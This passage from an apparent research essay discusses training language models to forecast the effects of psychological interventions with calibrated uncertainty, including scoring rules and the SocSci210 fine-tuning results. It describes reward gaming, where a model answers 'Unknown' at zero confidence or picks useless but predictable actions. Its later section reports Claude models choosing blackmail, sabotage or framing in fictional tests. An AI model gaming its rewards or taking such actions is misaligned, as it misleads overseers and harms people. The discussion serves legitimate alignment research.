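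However, using the Brier score as the only reward can make a model less accurate. The term p(1 − p) is also zero when p = 0, so a model can avoid the whole penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions. They found that models trained with badly designed rewards may answer "Unknown" with confidence 0.

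Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding one point for a correct answer. An honest model with probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it is rewarded for trying to get the answer right. But this depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty counts double, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. Giving up earns zero, so the model does better to give up whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. When Tan and colleagues trained a model with this reward on questions with missing paragraphs, its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On one set of maths problems accuracy fell to almost zero, and on another it hardly changed.

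Whether a particular exercise will help a particular person is usually a hard question in this sense. A badly balanced reward could teach a chatbot to say nothing useful about such questions.

With the balanced reward, Damani's model lost almost no accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training), and its confidence became informative. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it had stated more confidence in the right one 69% of the time. After ordinary training, it had done so 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

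On six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, the average gap was 21 points. This was much smaller than the 46 points after ordinary training or the 40 points before either kind of training, but still large. A separate model trained only to judge the first model's answers did nearly as well, with a gap of 24 points.

Damani and colleagues also found that a model could be highly confident in several incompatible answers. Researchers could check a model's beliefs about human psychology in a similar way, by asking it in separate conversations how likely it is that journals make people happier, have no effect or make them less happy. If the three probabilities add up to 150%, the model's confidence in any one answer is unreliable.

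Other teams have developed the idea further. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which a medical model bets on its answers and is penalised heavily for confident mistakes. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Including the reasoning could matter for psychological advice, where a model can reach a sensible suggestion through a false theory and then apply that theory to someone else.

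All of these methods need a way to mark an answer right or wrong, but the effect of an intervention is a number that a trial measures only approximately. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) comes closer to fitting this case, since it builds on Damani's method to train models to reason about distributions. Bereket and Leskovec, whom Tan and colleagues cite, warn in their paper's title that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, "Induces Overconfidence for Stochastic Outcomes". Trial results are stochastic outcomes because they are partly due to chance.

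### Scoring a forecast of an effect

A forecast of an effect needs a best guess and a measure of doubt. If the forecast is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the effect turns out to be x, a common proper scoring rule is the log score:

log score = −ln(σ√(2π)) − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

Higher is better. The first term penalises a wide forecast, and the second penalises a miss, much more heavily if the forecast was narrow.

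Suppose the true effect of a nudge is 1.4 percentage points. One model forecasts 10 points with a standard deviation of 2. It misses by 8.6 points, or 4.3 of its own standard deviations, and scores

−1.61 − 4.3² / 2 = −10.86

Another model forecasts 2 points with a standard deviation of 4. It misses by 0.15 standard deviations and scores

−2.31 − 0.15² / 2 = −2.32

The difference of 8.54 means that the second model had assigned about 5,100 times as much probability density to what happened. Here are those forecasts among some others:

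| Forecast | Standard deviation | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | −10.86 |
| 10 points | 8 | −3.58 |
| 2 points | 40 | −4.61 |
| 2 points | 4 | −2.32 |
| 0 points | 1 | −1.90 |
| 2 points | 1 | −1.10 |

The model that predicted 10 would recover most of its score by reporting more uncertainty. But too much uncertainty also lowers the score. A model that predicts 2 and allows for effects of 80 points in either direction scores worse than one that wrongly predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 8. A confident forecast of roughly no effect also scores better than the vague forecast of 2, so any training scheme needs the zero-effect forecast as a comparison.

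In practice, nobody knows the true effect is 1.4. A trial gives an estimate with a standard error, so the score should use σ² + SE² in place of σ². Otherwise, even a model that predicted every true effect exactly would have to widen its forecasts to cover the noise in the trials, and its stated uncertainty would reflect sample sizes more than how well it can predict people.

### What SocSci210 taught its models

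*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effort to train models on social science experiments. Its dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments on nationally representative American samples. Each answer comes with the person's demographic profile and a description of what they had read or seen. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

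Their main measure is the average distance one would have to move the predicted answers along the scale to match the real ones, where the whole scale has length 1. They also measured accuracy, which is 100% minus the average error for each person as a percentage of the scale. These are the results for the 40 new experiments:

| | Distance from real answers | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
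| Qwen2.5-14B as released | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on the answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Uniform guessing | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Real answers, resampled | 0.125 | – |

The fine-tuned model's distance was 26% smaller than the released model's, but the released model was no better than uniform guessing by this measure. Prompting the released model to reason achieved most of the same improvement without any training. In the conference version of the paper, Kolluri and colleagues report 36% instead of 26%.

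The drop in individual accuracy may not be a failure. Suppose ten men with the same profile answer a question on a scale from 0 to 2, and five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. If accuracy measures how close each guess is to the real answer, a model that always guesses 1 is 60% accurate, while a model that draws its guesses at random from the true distribution is only 54% accurate. Kolluri and colleagues found that always guessing the middle of the scale beat drawing from the real answers in 30% of cases, even though that guess contains no information about people.

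These gains are all in predicting answers. The paper cites earlier findings that models overestimate effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and often get their direction wrong, but it doesn't report whether fine-tuning reduced either problem. Kolluri and colleagues are right that every effect depends on the distributions of answers, and a model that predicted the distributions perfectly would also predict the effects perfectly. But suppose a message moves the average answer on a seven-point scale from 3.0 to 3.1, which is 0.017 of the scale's length. If the message shifts everybody slightly, a model that ignored it would add at most 0.017 to its distance. The fine-tuned model's distance is already 0.151, so the measure could hardly detect whether the model had accounted for the effect.

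The most impressive result has the same weakness. When the team trained a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on some of an experiment's conditions and tested it on others, the distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models may learn how a change in conditions affects people's responses. It is at least as likely that the model learned how people answer those particular questions, and that most treatments barely changed the answers. One could tell these explanations apart by comparing the model with a baseline that copies the answers from the other conditions and so predicts no effect. The team didn't report that comparison, but its data and models are public, so someone else could make it.

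The models that Batistoni and colleagues fine-tuned on related studies disagreed widely about how a payment affects vaccination, which gives some reason for doubt.

### The parts of a training scheme

A scheme for teaching a model the limits of its psychology would need several parts. Researchers have tried pieces of most of them, usually for another purpose:

| Part | What researchers have tried | What is still mainly a proposal |
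|---|---|---|
| Labels for kinds of evidence | Fine-tuning with a prompt that identifies data from an experiment | Labelling psychological claims as observed, randomised or replicated |
| Forecasts scored against trials | Testing finished models on new trials | Using the score as a reward in training |
| The zero-effect forecast | Comparing simulations and forecasts with it | Deciding which trained model to keep by it |
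| New populations and behaviours | Holding out whole experiments, all on Americans | Holding out countries, age groups and kinds of behaviour |
| Reward for choosing an action | Rewards for not answering when unsure | Rewarding the choice between advising, asking, testing and leaving alone |

Labels would work best on paired examples. One training example could state that people who keep a journal are 24 points more likely to be happy and label this a survey result. Another could give the same figure but label it the result of a large randomised trial. The model would have to forecast what happens if people start keeping journals, and the correct forecasts for the two examples would differ greatly. If the examples were identical apart from the label, the model could not succeed by relying on the positive associations of the word "journal". There is already some evidence that labels help,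 since Gui and Toubia's description of their experiment was most useful when the training data also included ordinary purchase records.

The labels have to be right. Abstracts use causal language loosely, so each label would have to come from the study's methods or registered plan. An AI system could do much of this work, as one did for SocSci210. That system processed 210 of 321 studies, but a study counted as a success if the system's code ran and produced some output, and the team deliberately avoided manual intervention. This criterion could miss swapped labels for the treated and untreated groups, which would teach a model the effect backwards.

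The training data must include trials that failed, because a proper scoring rule encourages accurate probabilities only for the kind of results a model is scored on. In the earlier example, a letter raises vaccination by 1 point but its published trials average 3.65. The published results vary by only about 0.6 points, so a model trained on them would earn the best scores by forecasting 3.65 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Its forecasts would be well calibrated for published trials but far too high for the letter's actual effect. Complete records like those of the American nudge teams are therefore much more valuable for training than one would expect from their number.

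Rewarding good choices is harder than rewarding good forecasts. Tan and colleagues build on a quiz that Kalai and colleagues described in 2026. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A mistake loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The same rule applies to deciding when to act on a person, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of t / (1 − t). Tan's team proves that when the reward is averaged over many values of t, a model gains nothing by misstating its confidence or giving up.

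An adviser has more options than a quiz contestant. Suppose an exercise is worth 10 to a user it suits and costs 10 to one it doesn't. A question that would reveal which kind of user this is costs 1, in time and patience:

| Chance that the exercise suits the user | Suggest it now | Ask first | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 40% | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 0 |

Asking is best whenever the chance is between 10% and 90%, and a model that never asks loses the most near the middle of that range. Always asking wastes people's time. Proposing a trial makes sense when the user doesn't know the answer either, and when many other people face the same choice.

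Past trials could supply part of this reward. The model would read the plan of a finished trial and decide whether to offer the intervention. Its reward would be the measured effect minus the cost if it offered the intervention, and zero if it didn't. Each measured effect is noisy, but the errors average out across trials if people were assigned at random and no trials are missing. Rewarding good questions would also require trials that recorded people's answers before the intervention and reported the effect for each answer.

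Simulated users are available in any number, but they would be a risky substitute for those missing trials because they respond according to a language model's theory of psychology. If that theory is wrong, training on their responses would reward the adviser for making the same mistake.

### How the training could go wrong

A model could learn to predict no effect every time. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the model knows enough for its best guesses to have a correlation of r with them. Compared with giving every intervention the same well-calibrated forecast of zero, using that knowledge raises the average log score by

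−½ × ln(1 − r²)

For r = 0.5, this is 0.14, whereas the confident forecast of 10 points scored 8.54 less than the modest one. Training would therefore quickly teach a model to avoid confident mistakes, but then offer very little further reward for learning which interventions work. Subtracting the zero-effect forecast's score from the reward wouldn't change this, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the model's forecast. It would only make it easier to see that the model had learned nothing more.

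It would be better to choose trials for the training set by type of intervention than by result, so that the set includes defaults and long conversations as well as reminder letters. Adding more trials because they found large effects would recreate publication bias.

The problem gets worse if the model also chooses the action and is rewarded for predicting its effect. The easiest way to predict correctly is then to choose a useless action with a predictable effect, much as a model rewarded only for calibration can score well by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. To avoid this, the reward has to include the benefit to the user.

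A model could also score well by recalling known studies. If it has memorised the result of a famous experiment, a narrow forecast is justified and the scoring rule will reward it. The model may then learn to make narrow forecasts about new interventions too, where it has no result to recall. Trials too recent for a model to have memorised, like those Vivalt used, are scarce, and a trial used to train a model can't also be used to test it fairly.

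A poorly chosen measure can reward vague predictions. Suppose the reward depends only on whether 80% of the model's ranges contain the result. For four interventions in five, the model could give a range from −100 to 100 points, and for the fifth a range so narrow that it always misses. Exactly 80% of its ranges would contain the result, even if the model had no information about the interventions' effects. The log score penalises this, but users' ratings may not penalise vagueness, because users can't show that a chatbot was wrong if it said only that something may help some people.

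Even sound rewards can bias a model's confidence. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards that a model can't exploit by giving up, and found that those penalising overconfidence more tended to produce less confident models. A developer might want a less confident chatbot to advise vulnerable people. But if the chatbot says 50% when the truth is 70%, users may turn down good advice, so it seems better to keep the forecast honest and apply the extra caution to the decision.

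The hardest problem may be the small number of trials. SocSci210 has millions of answers but only 1,194 experimental conditions. If one condition in each of the 210 experiments is the baseline, there are 984 treatments to learn from, or about one for every 3,000 answers.

Checking whether the training worked also takes many trials. Suppose a model gives an 80% range for the result of each of 36 independent trials. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the share of ranges that contain the result will typically differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take around 1,600 trials, and checking the model separately on sleep, grief, debt and exercise would take far more.

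### Whether caution would carry over

A model might do well in every training situation and still be careless elsewhere. Research on alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, gives some idea of how likely that is.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes fictional tests in which a Claude model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

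Training on about 3 million tokens of examples in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of temptations. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit, while training on situations like the test had not reduced bad behaviour in audits of other situations. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

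For psychology, this suggests training a model to explain why the happiness of people who keep journals doesn't show how keeping one would affect someone else. A thousand examples of caution about journals might teach it to be cautious only on that topic. The analogy is loose because declining to blackmail someone doesn't require skill in causal inference. Kutasov and colleagues also don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

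Claude 4's training in avoiding harm consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and the researchers think this largely explains why it misbehaved when it could use tools. A chatbot that learned caution only in conversation might send a user ten reminders a day once it controls the notifications. Adding descriptions of tools to Claude 4's training conversations, even of tools that were useless for the task, helped somewhat.

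Other results on training with documents are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the documents. But a similar approach mostly failed in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. The models differed on questions close to those documents, but they mostly scored about the same in realistic conversations. When they acted as agents, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents.

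The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. OpenAI's documents included the AI's reasons for its choice, so giving reasons isn't enough by itself.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods for 10 known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems hadn't used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All 10 problems already had public benchmarks, so using this approach on unjustified psychological intervention would need one too, built from trials with known effects.

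Lindsey (2026), however, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's remarks about confounders to learn whether it took them into account when giving advice.

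A better test would vary the evidence and check whether the model's advice changes. After training a model on examples about journaling and exercise, a researcher could give it an unfamiliar problem, such as a family quarrel over money, without prompting it to consider causes or experiments. The evidence for the suggested remedy would be a survey in one version and a large trial with similar families in another. If the model recommended the remedy equally strongly in both, its caution would not have carried over to the new problem.
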